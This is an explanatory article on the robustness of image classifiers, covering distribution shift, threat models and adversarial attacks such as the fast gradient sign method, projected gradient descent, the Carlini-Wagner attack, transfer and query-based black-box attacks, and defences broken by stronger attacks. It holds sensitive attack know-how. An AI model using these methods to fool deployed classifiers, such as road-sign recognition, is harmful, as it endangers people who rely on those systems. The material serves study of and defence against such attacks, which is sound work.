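# Adversarial examples and distribution shift: how machine learning systems fail on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

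## What a robustness failure is

Robustness in machine learning is the extent to which a system keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the ones its developers trained and tested it on. Someone may deliberately alter an input to make the system give a wrong output; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The data in use can also stop resembling the training data without anyone intending it, because the weather, the camera or the patient population has changed, and this is called distribution shift. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates robustness to deliberate tampering from robustness to sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and drift over time.

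In both cases, a system with an excellent test score can fail in use because of what a test score measures. Explaining this takes a few concepts, which are easiest to introduce with a single example, a classifier that names road signs from a car's camera.

### How a classifier works

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Here the input, x, is a photograph, and the label, y, is the kind of sign it shows. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a study of training methods for bad weather, used 32-by-32-pixel images of 14 kinds of sign. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into 14 numbers, one for each kind of sign, that add up to 1. People usually read the 14 numbers as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the largest number.

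The classifier's output for a given input depends on its parameters, written θ, which are the adjustable numbers inside the function. A modern neural network has millions of them or more. Training searches for good values of θ using a loss function, ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is when the correct label is known. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.01 if the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%.

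The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A training program computes the gradient on a small batch of labelled images, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculus can also hold the parameters fixed and give the slope of the loss for each pixel value. An attacker can use these slopes to change an image so that the loss rises.

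A low loss on the training set, the images used for this search, proves little by itself. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a student who memorises old exam papers with one who learns the pattern behind them. The first student does better if the old questions are repeated but may freeze if they are not. Large neural networks can memorise too, so developers hold back a separate test set and measure the finished classifier on it. Because the classifier no longer changes, the measurement is an estimate of an average, like an opinion poll, and can be very precise. On 3,334 test images, the number *From Snow to Rain* used for each weather condition, a measured accuracy of 95% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

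The precision applies only to images of the same sort, though. The procedure assumes that training and test data are drawn independently from one distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label. Without some such assumption, *Dive into Deep Learning* says, "we would be dead in the water". Developers seldom check this assumption. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) points out that a proper statistical test on data with thousands of dimensions would take vast datasets and a lot of computing, so in practice people rely on what they know about the domain.

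### Average loss, shifted loss and worst-case loss

Call the distribution of the training data P, and call the distribution in use Q, where it differs. Write f_θ(x) for the classifier's output on image x, and E_P for the average over image-label pairs drawn from P. An ordinary test estimates the average loss on P:

E_P ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Distribution shift calls for the same average on the other distribution, the shifted loss:

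E_Q ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

For an adversarial attack the images still come from P, but an attacker may now add a perturbation δ to each of them before the classifier receives it. The result is the worst-case loss:

E_P max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ of size ε or less

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers often measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single pixel value. By this measure, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss on P is one minus the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The worst-case loss is one minus the robust accuracy, the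 share it still labels correctly under attack.

The worst-case loss can never be lower than the average loss on P, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. The shifted loss has no such lower bound, and it could be lower than the loss on P if, for example, the car only ever drives at noon in good weather. But if we don't know how Q relates to P, a good score on P doesn't limit how high the loss on Q can be. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes this point about standard training, which minimises the average loss on the source data and offers no protection when the target data differ.

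The shifted loss and the worst-case loss are also hard to measure, for different reasons. To estimate the shifted loss, developers need labelled examples from Q, and they may have none before deployment. For the worst-case loss, they already have the images but must find the perturbation of each one that maximizes the loss. Robey (2024) explains in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the usual gradient-based searches are not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation of a neural network's input. Any particular attack therefore gives only a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and a published robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one. A better attack can lower the published figure even if the classifier stays the same.

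Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, treats attacks as a synthetic kind of distribution shift. This works formally, because the altered images have their own distribution. But unlike a shift caused by snow on the road, this one depends on the classifier under attack and changes whenever the developers retrain it.

A description of a system as "robust" is incomplete unless it says what the system is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote's definition therefore requires a target that should stay stable (such as the accuracy of the road-sign classifier), a modifier that may vary (the images it receives), a range for the variation (snow up to some severity) and a tolerance (a loss of no more than five points). They would allow a much larger tolerance for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers than for a tool that supports clinical decisions. They also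 require a classifier to perform well on P before it can count as robust.

The range matters because results on one kind of change do not carry over to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this for systems that learn by trial and error, and the same seems to be true of road sign recognition. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a benchmark, TS-1M, with separate tests for signs from other regions, rare signs and unclear images. Models differed in how well they handled new regions and rare signs.

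There is also a limit to how robust a useful classifier can be. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign can be morphed into one of a speed-limit sign in steps smaller than ε, with a realistic image at every step. If the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε of any realistic image, the label cannot change at any step, so the classifier labels the speed-limit sign a stop sign. Hornischer proves more generally that, under this assumption about images, a classifier with the same fixed range of robustness around every input must give every input the same label, which makes it useless. Robust accuracy can still be high, because it is an average and few real photographs may lie near the border between two kinds of sign. Hornischer thinks a probabilistic notion of robustness is a promising replacement for requiring the same ε everywhere.

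### Three kinds of distribution shift

Snow on a sign changes the image but not the sign's meaning. *From Snow to Rain* trained classifiers on 19,610 clear images, then tested them on snow and rain at five levels of severity, from mild to extreme. Each level is in effect a different Q, so the results show how the shifted loss changes as the weather gets worse.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), does not. For example, a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs may have to label cartoons, which look different even though the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The definitions here follow Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, and the everyday examples come from *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning.

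In label shift, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, suppose a program diagnoses illness from symptoms, and a disease becomes more common. The disease still causes the same symptoms, but the program should now assign it a higher probability given the same cough.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct label. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a program that has learned the name used in one region will mislabel the same drink in another.

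The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Developers can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training image by its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If snowy images are ten times as common in use as they were in training, each one counts ten times. Estimating the weights takes only unlabelled images from the new setting. The method fails for images with zero probability under P, because the weight would be infinite, so a training set without snow cannot be reweighted into a snowy one. For label shift, developers can work out the new label frequencies from the classifier's outputs and a table of how often it mistakes each label for each other one, provided that no new labels have appeared. Concept shift is harder to correct because somebody has to collect new labels. If everyone started calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the pictures would stay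 the same, so developers could not detect the change from the pictures alone.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. When a self-driving car crosses a border, the signs may look different, some types may be more or less common, and perhaps one familiar shape will have a new meaning.

### Threat models

An attacker who puts a small sticker on a stop sign can lead a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign, and researchers have studied attacks on real road signs. Whether a given classifier would withstand tampering depends on who is doing it, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

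*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life in which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the attacker's goal is to violate the system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. The person with the sticker is attacking integrity, because the classifier keeps working but gives a wrong answer. This attacker can alter the sign but not the camera or the software.

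Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the model's internals. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual case, in which the attacker can only send inputs and receive outputs. Apostol Vassilev of NIST adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore practise on their own model. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be practical to defend an unpublished system against attackers who get few queries or none.

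They were more doubtful about the small perturbation budget, which they considered a useful simplification that had received too much of the field's attention. Malware doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to evade a detector, and someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it. The sticker also falls outside the budget, because it changes only a few pixels but changes them by more than the 8/255 allowed per pixel value. High robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore little evidence of robustness to stickers.

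These definitions exclude two related problems. One is data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, for instance to plant a hidden trigger, whereas an adversarial example alters only the input to a trained model. The other is a badly chosen objective, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* classes as a "specification" problem in a series from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In that case the system does what its designers asked for rather than what they wanted, and it can fail even on ordinary inputs.

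### Signs outside the list

The last difficulty for the road-sign classifier is a kind of sign that was never in its training data. Its 14 outputs add up to 1 for any picture, so it cannot answer "none of these", and one of the 14 labels will score highest. CSET gives the more everyday example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fish. Robustness cannot mean getting the label right in these cases, because the right label is not among the options.

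Familiar signs can be nearly as difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues collected examples of stop signs that were tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Drivers should ignore some stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are a great many of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues judged that even petabytes of driving data had not made models robust to such scenes.

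Robustness is separate from uncertainty, which concerns whether a system's output shows when it might be wrong. A classifier that misreads a snow-covered sign may report low confidence, in which case the car can slow down or hand over to the driver, or it may report 99% confidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a road-sign system with 41 trained classes and an additional "unknown" output. When shown a type of directional board absent from its training data, the system returned "unknown" with 91% confidence. This was a single frame, so it is evidence that such a system can withhold a label, but it doesn't measure how reliably the system does so.

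Uncertainty estimates also differ from robustness in how they treat unlikely cases. Freiesleben and Grote write that robustness treats every change within the stated range equally, so one bad case is enough to break it, while uncertainty weighs cases by how likely they are. A model's low uncertainty can therefore be justified on average even if an improbable input would cause a disastrous failure. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. Developers can measure it on ordinary test data, but an attacker need not supply ordinary data. In an example from Mądry's *Robust ML*, a classifier labels a picture "airplane" with 91% confidence, then labels it "radiator" with 99% confidence after a faint, carefully chosen pattern is added.

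## The altered panda photograph: how adversarial examples are made

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and showed how to make one for the best image classifiers of the time, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a small perturbation for each that made AlexNet label it "ostrich", whatever it showed. Over 64 images, the average perturbation was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They picked the images at random and reported that the method worked on every image they tried, with every network they studied.

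Papers on attacking machine learning systems go back to at least 2004, according to Mądry's lecture slides, *Machine Learning*. The new and surprising finding was that networks with excellent test scores could fail on images that people could hardly tell from the originals.

Szegedy and colleagues set up the attack as a search for the nearest image with a chosen label. For an image x and a target label t, the problem is to

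minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = t

while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Here f(x) is the label that the classifier returns, and ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the perturbation: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label t, and searched for a suitable weight.

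Random changes are much less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, people could barely read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a newer ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

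The perturbation of 0.007 is measured on GoogLeNet's internal scale, where it is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change is too small to show up in such a file. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the more precise numbers that go into the network. The panda is therefore better evidence of how the network responds to its input than of what an attacker could do by uploading a picture. That attack would need a slightly larger perturbation.

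### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy's search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda's perturbation with a single gradient calculation, which they called the fast gradient sign method.

Write L(x) for the loss on image x, with the classifier's parameters and the correct label held fixed. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the slopes of the loss for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each slope times each move:

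L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make this as large as possible without moving any pixel value by more than ε. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. If a slope is positive, the best move is +ε, and if it is negative, the best move is −ε. In both cases the term adds ε times the absolute value of the slope. Doing this for every pixel value gives

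x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the list of slopes and "sign" replaces each one with +1 or −1. A slope of 3 and a slope of 0.01 lead to the same move, because the budget applies to each pixel value separately and the attacker saves nothing by leaving one alone.

This measure of size, the largest single change, is called ℓ∞. Under the ℓ2 measure, the attacker has one total to divide among the pixels, so the best single step changes each pixel in proportion to its slope.

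The panda attack was untargeted, so any wrong label would do. Szegedy's attack was targeted, with the label "ostrich" chosen in advance. To make the fast gradient sign method targeted, an attacker computes the loss as if the target were the correct label and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it, to lower this loss. An untargeted attack is easier but may achieve less. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include many breeds of dog, for example, and an attacker gains little by getting one terrier labelled as another.

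Goodfellow and colleagues also used the method on MNIST, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and got a simple linear classifier to mislabel 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, a type of neural network that was then among the best on this task, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

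### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples starts with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 inputs and multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. It adds the results to get a score, and a positive score means "gibbon". An attacker may move each input by 0.01.

If the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights, each move adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and the 1,000 moves together add 1.0. If the attacker chooses each direction at random instead, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Each input moves by the same amount in both cases, but the effect is about 30 times larger when the directions match the signs of the weights.

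A rise in the score from −0.5 to 0.5 takes the probability of "gibbon" from 38% to 62% under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities. With 10,000 inputs, the same tiny moves would raise the score by 10, enough to take the probability from under 1% to over 99%. For n inputs with weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, while random moves shift it by about εm√n. The attacker can therefore shift the score about √n times as far as random noise does, or 55 times as far for the 3,072 numbers in a small road-sign image. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are.

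This is why Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, rather than extreme nonlinearity or overfitting, as earlier speculation had. The example involves neither, and real linear classifiers have the same weakness. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of adversarially altered images. Modern neural networks also consist largely of linear operations, because these make training easier, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

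Goodfellow and colleagues had some evidence for this from a very different kind of model, a radial basis function network, which is confident only when an input is close to a stored pattern. Under attack it still mislabelled 55.4% of the MNIST images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks generalise too poorly to be a practical alternative. When the researchers tried to build deeper models on similar lines, they could not train the ones that resisted attack to a low error rate, even on the training set.

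Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions, so the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, individually improbable but scattered close to almost every image, like the rational numbers among the reals.

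*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the explanation were literally right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and a line in the attack direction tended to cross more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

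This result rules out the strict version of the explanation, but the arithmetic still holds. The attack only requires most of the slopes to keep their signs over the short distance the image moves, so the network doesn't have to be exactly linear. Later explanations focus more on the training data than on the shape of the network.

### Projected gradient descent

If the slopes change along the way, an attacker can do better by taking small steps and recalculating. Mądry and four colleagues made this the standard approach in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their method, projected gradient descent, works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

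1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. If a pixel value started at 100 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a value of 109 becomes 108.
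4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising or the computing allowance runs out.
5. Restart from other random points, and keep the most successful perturbation.

With a step size of α, and Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 amount to

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)))

Projected gradient descent increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. With an ℓ2 budget, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the program shrinks all of it by the same factor until its length is ε.

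An attack can enforce the budget at every step of the search or trim the perturbation once at the end. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with a cap on the change to each pixel value. One attack succeeded on 92% of images when the program enforced the cap at every step, but on only 47% when it trimmed the finished perturbation. For a second attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. When the program enforces the cap at every step, later steps can make up for what the cap removes.

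Restarts help because a search that only climbs can get stuck on a low peak. Mądry and his colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points per image and found that the final losses were all similar. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, so a network that withstands projected gradient descent should withstand those too. The experiments support this conclusion but do not prove it. Small differences between runs can still matter for images near the edge of the budget. On 700 ImageNet photographs, Shirian and colleagues raised the success rate of a related attack from 88.7% to 92.4% by running it five times instead of once. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) adds that restarts are especially useful against models trained to resist attack.

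### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Projected gradient descent starts with a budget and looks for a perturbation that fits. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returned to Szegedy's original problem of finding the smallest perturbation that works. The ℓ2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target label. The penalty g is calculated from the network's raw scores, the numbers it computes before converting them to probabilities. It equals the highest score among the other labels minus the target's score, or zero if the target's score is already the highest. If "stop sign" has the highest score, 9, and the target "speed limit" has a score of 4, the penalty is 5. Once "speed limit" scores highest, only the size of the perturbation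 is left to reduce.

The weight c balances the two terms. If it is too low, the program keeps the perturbation tiny and never reaches the target label. If it is too high, the program reaches the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this by writing each value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, where w can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value is always valid, and an ordinary optimisation program can adjust w freely.

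The attack was slower than the fast gradient sign method but much stronger. It defeated a proposed defence called defensive distillation. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that other attacks barely succeeded against this defence.

These attacks also give more information, because they return a distance for each image instead of only showing whether an attack succeeded within one budget. If an attack finds perturbations smaller than 0.5 for 30% of the test images, and the classifier already mislabels another 5%, then its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is at most 65%. The same run gives an upper limit on robust accuracy for every other budget.

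### Attacks without access to the model

All the methods so far are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can use them on a substitute model and rely on transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues tested how well perturbations transfer between networks by dividing the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and training a network of the same design on each. Perturbations that fooled the first network on every test image caused the second to mislabel 5.9% of the images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This is a weak effect, but these were the smallest perturbations that would fool the first network. Enlarging them from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the second network's error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size gave 2.7%. An attacker can therefore improve transfer by using a larger perturbation than the substitute requires. The Carlini-Wagner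 attack has a setting for this, which keeps the program running until the target label leads by a chosen margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues found much stronger transfer with larger changes. They trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST from different random starting points and combined their outputs. Adversarial examples made for just one of the networks, with ε at 0.25, caused the combination to mislabel 87.9% of the images. Making the examples for all twelve together raised this only to 91.1%.

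Different models also tend to make the same mistake. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example made for the maxout network, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights will roughly align with the others'. They acknowledged that this did not explain every shared mistake.

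To make a substitute, an attacker can train a model on similar public data, or send images to the target system and train on the labels it returns. Mądry's slides call the second approach model stealing. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute and sends the resulting image to the target.

An attacker can instead attack the target directly through repeated queries. If the system returns its confidence in each label, the attacker can estimate a slope by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two answers. Estimating one gradient this way takes 6,144 queries for an image of 3,072 numbers, and a full attack needs many gradients. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixel values at once in random patterns. If the system returns only a label, they can start from a different image that already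 has the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, checking after each step that the label is still wrong. Mądry lists six papers on query attacks from 2017 and 2018. Estimated gradients are less informative than exact ones, though, and the most robust models in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* resisted such attacks considerably better than those with full access to the model.

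Attacks that rely on transfer are harder to stop than those that rely on repeated queries. A company can limit the number of queries, or block a customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures, but neither measure stops someone who develops the attack on a substitute model and sends a single image. One successful image may also work against several companies' products, especially if the companies trained their models on similar data. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended that anyone proposing a defence attack the defended model directly with a strong method, and also show that high-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended model fail to transfer to it.

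### What counts as a small change

Each of these attacks depends on a measure of the size of the change to the image, and different measures can give different sizes for the same change. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, researchers use ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, and ℓ0, which counts how many values have changed. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

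Suppose an attacker moves all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. The perturbation is just within the ℓ∞ budget, but its ℓ2 size is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and its ℓ1 size is about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. If the attacker instead changes a single value by 0.5, the perturbation is within the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 defended models under all four measures. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of the CIFAR-10 models against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Each model's developers had trained it to resist perturbations that were small by a particular measure.

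| Measure used in training | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ1 budget of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The model in the first row ranked first among the 20 CIFAR-10 models in Scionis and colleagues' overall ℓ∞ ranking, which takes every budget into account, but it was in the bottom half under each of the other measures. The model in the last row ranked first under ℓ0 and had almost no resistance to anything else. The three budgets are conventions, so a low figure in one column could mean that its budget allows the attacker larger changes. That can't fully explain the first model's 9.1% under ℓ1, because the second model kept 52.0% under the same budget.

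Even with one measure, the ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places. They recommend reporting robust accuracy over the whole range of budgets.

Two perturbations of the same size can also look very different. An attacker who must keep the ℓ1 size below a limit can make large changes to a few pixel values or small changes to many. Attacks designed for ℓ1 usually do the former. Shirian and colleagues tested three of these attacks on undefended models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, with a cap on how much any one value could change. In every combination, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. For one attack on ImageNet photographs, they compared capped and uncapped perturbations with nearly the same ℓ1 size. The largest change to a single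 value was typically about 117 steps out of 255 without the cap and 4 steps with it. Results were less consistent for models trained to resist attacks, and some attacks on those models needed the large changes.

The capped perturbations also scored as less noticeable on two automated measures of visual difference, although Shirian and colleagues did not test this with people. None of the four standard measures was designed to match human vision. Mądry's slides cite work in which rotating and shifting a photograph was enough to fool leading image classifiers. A slight rotation can greatly change a large share of the pixel values, so it may far exceed all the usual budgets while the picture looks much the same to a person.

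## The CIFAR-10 benchmark: a decade of defences

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each shows an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Developers train a classifier on 50,000 images and test it on the other 10,000. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of the test images right, so the set is no longer very useful for measuring progress in image recognition. It remains a standard test of defences against adversarial examples, partly because some attacks need thousands of passes through the network for each image, and small images make each pass faster.

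The usual attacker in these tests has full access to the classifier, knows how the defence works and succeeds by causing any wrong label. The perturbation budget lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. Under these attacks, the accuracy of an undefended classifier falls to about zero. Researchers judge a defence by its robust accuracy. Any particular attack gives only an upper limit on this figure, so a defence can look good because nobody has attacked it well, as happened many times between 2016 and 2020.

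### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues presented a prominent early defence, defensive distillation, in 2016. The developer trains one network on the labelled images, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The developer removes this division after training.

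At a temperature of 100, training divides the network's raw scores by 100. For a label to get a probability of about 99%, its raw score must lead by about 500, which becomes 5 after the division. Without the division, a lead of 500 gives the runner-up a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradients of the loss then also round to zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

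Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) recall in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that defensive distillation had seemed to cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which avoids the rounding by using the raw scores, succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation. Distillation had left the adversarial examples in place and only stopped the usual gradient from leading to them.

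### Adversarial training

A more direct approach is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* stated the goal as a min-max problem, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case loss:

min over θ of E_P max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum again over all permitted δ

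For each batch of training images, the program first works on the inner maximisation, the attacker's task, by holding the parameters fixed and running projected gradient descent on every image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and his colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 each. The program then works on the outer minimisation, the developer's task, by holding the altered images fixed and taking one ordinary training step to reduce the loss on them. Since this step changes the network, the program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

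Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, gives conditions under which the altered images can be held fixed when computing the gradient, even though changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Under those conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell consistently during training.

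Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

The 2017 network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so the defence lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. On the much easier MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 89.3% against the strongest attack in the paper.

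Mądry and his colleagues found that adversarial training works only if the training attack is strong enough. When they trained on images altered by the fast gradient sign method at the full perturbation budget, the network learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

The network also has to be large enough. Some small networks that learned the task well with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained adversarially. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each training image from the boxes around images with other labels, which can take a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

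### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each had reported resistance to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, in which the slopes an attacker computes are missing, random or useless, although small perturbations that change the label still exist. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partially, using a different technique for each way of hiding a gradient.

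Some defences convert pixel values in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp to compute the slopes. These slopes are slightly wrong, but good enough to guide an attack over many steps. Thermometer encoding had a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests, and this attack reduced it to zero.

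Other defences hide the gradient with randomness. One resized each ImageNet photograph by a random amount and added a border of random width. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attackers averaged the gradients over many draws. The defence's developers had dismissed a similar attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy, which the averaging attack reduced to zero.

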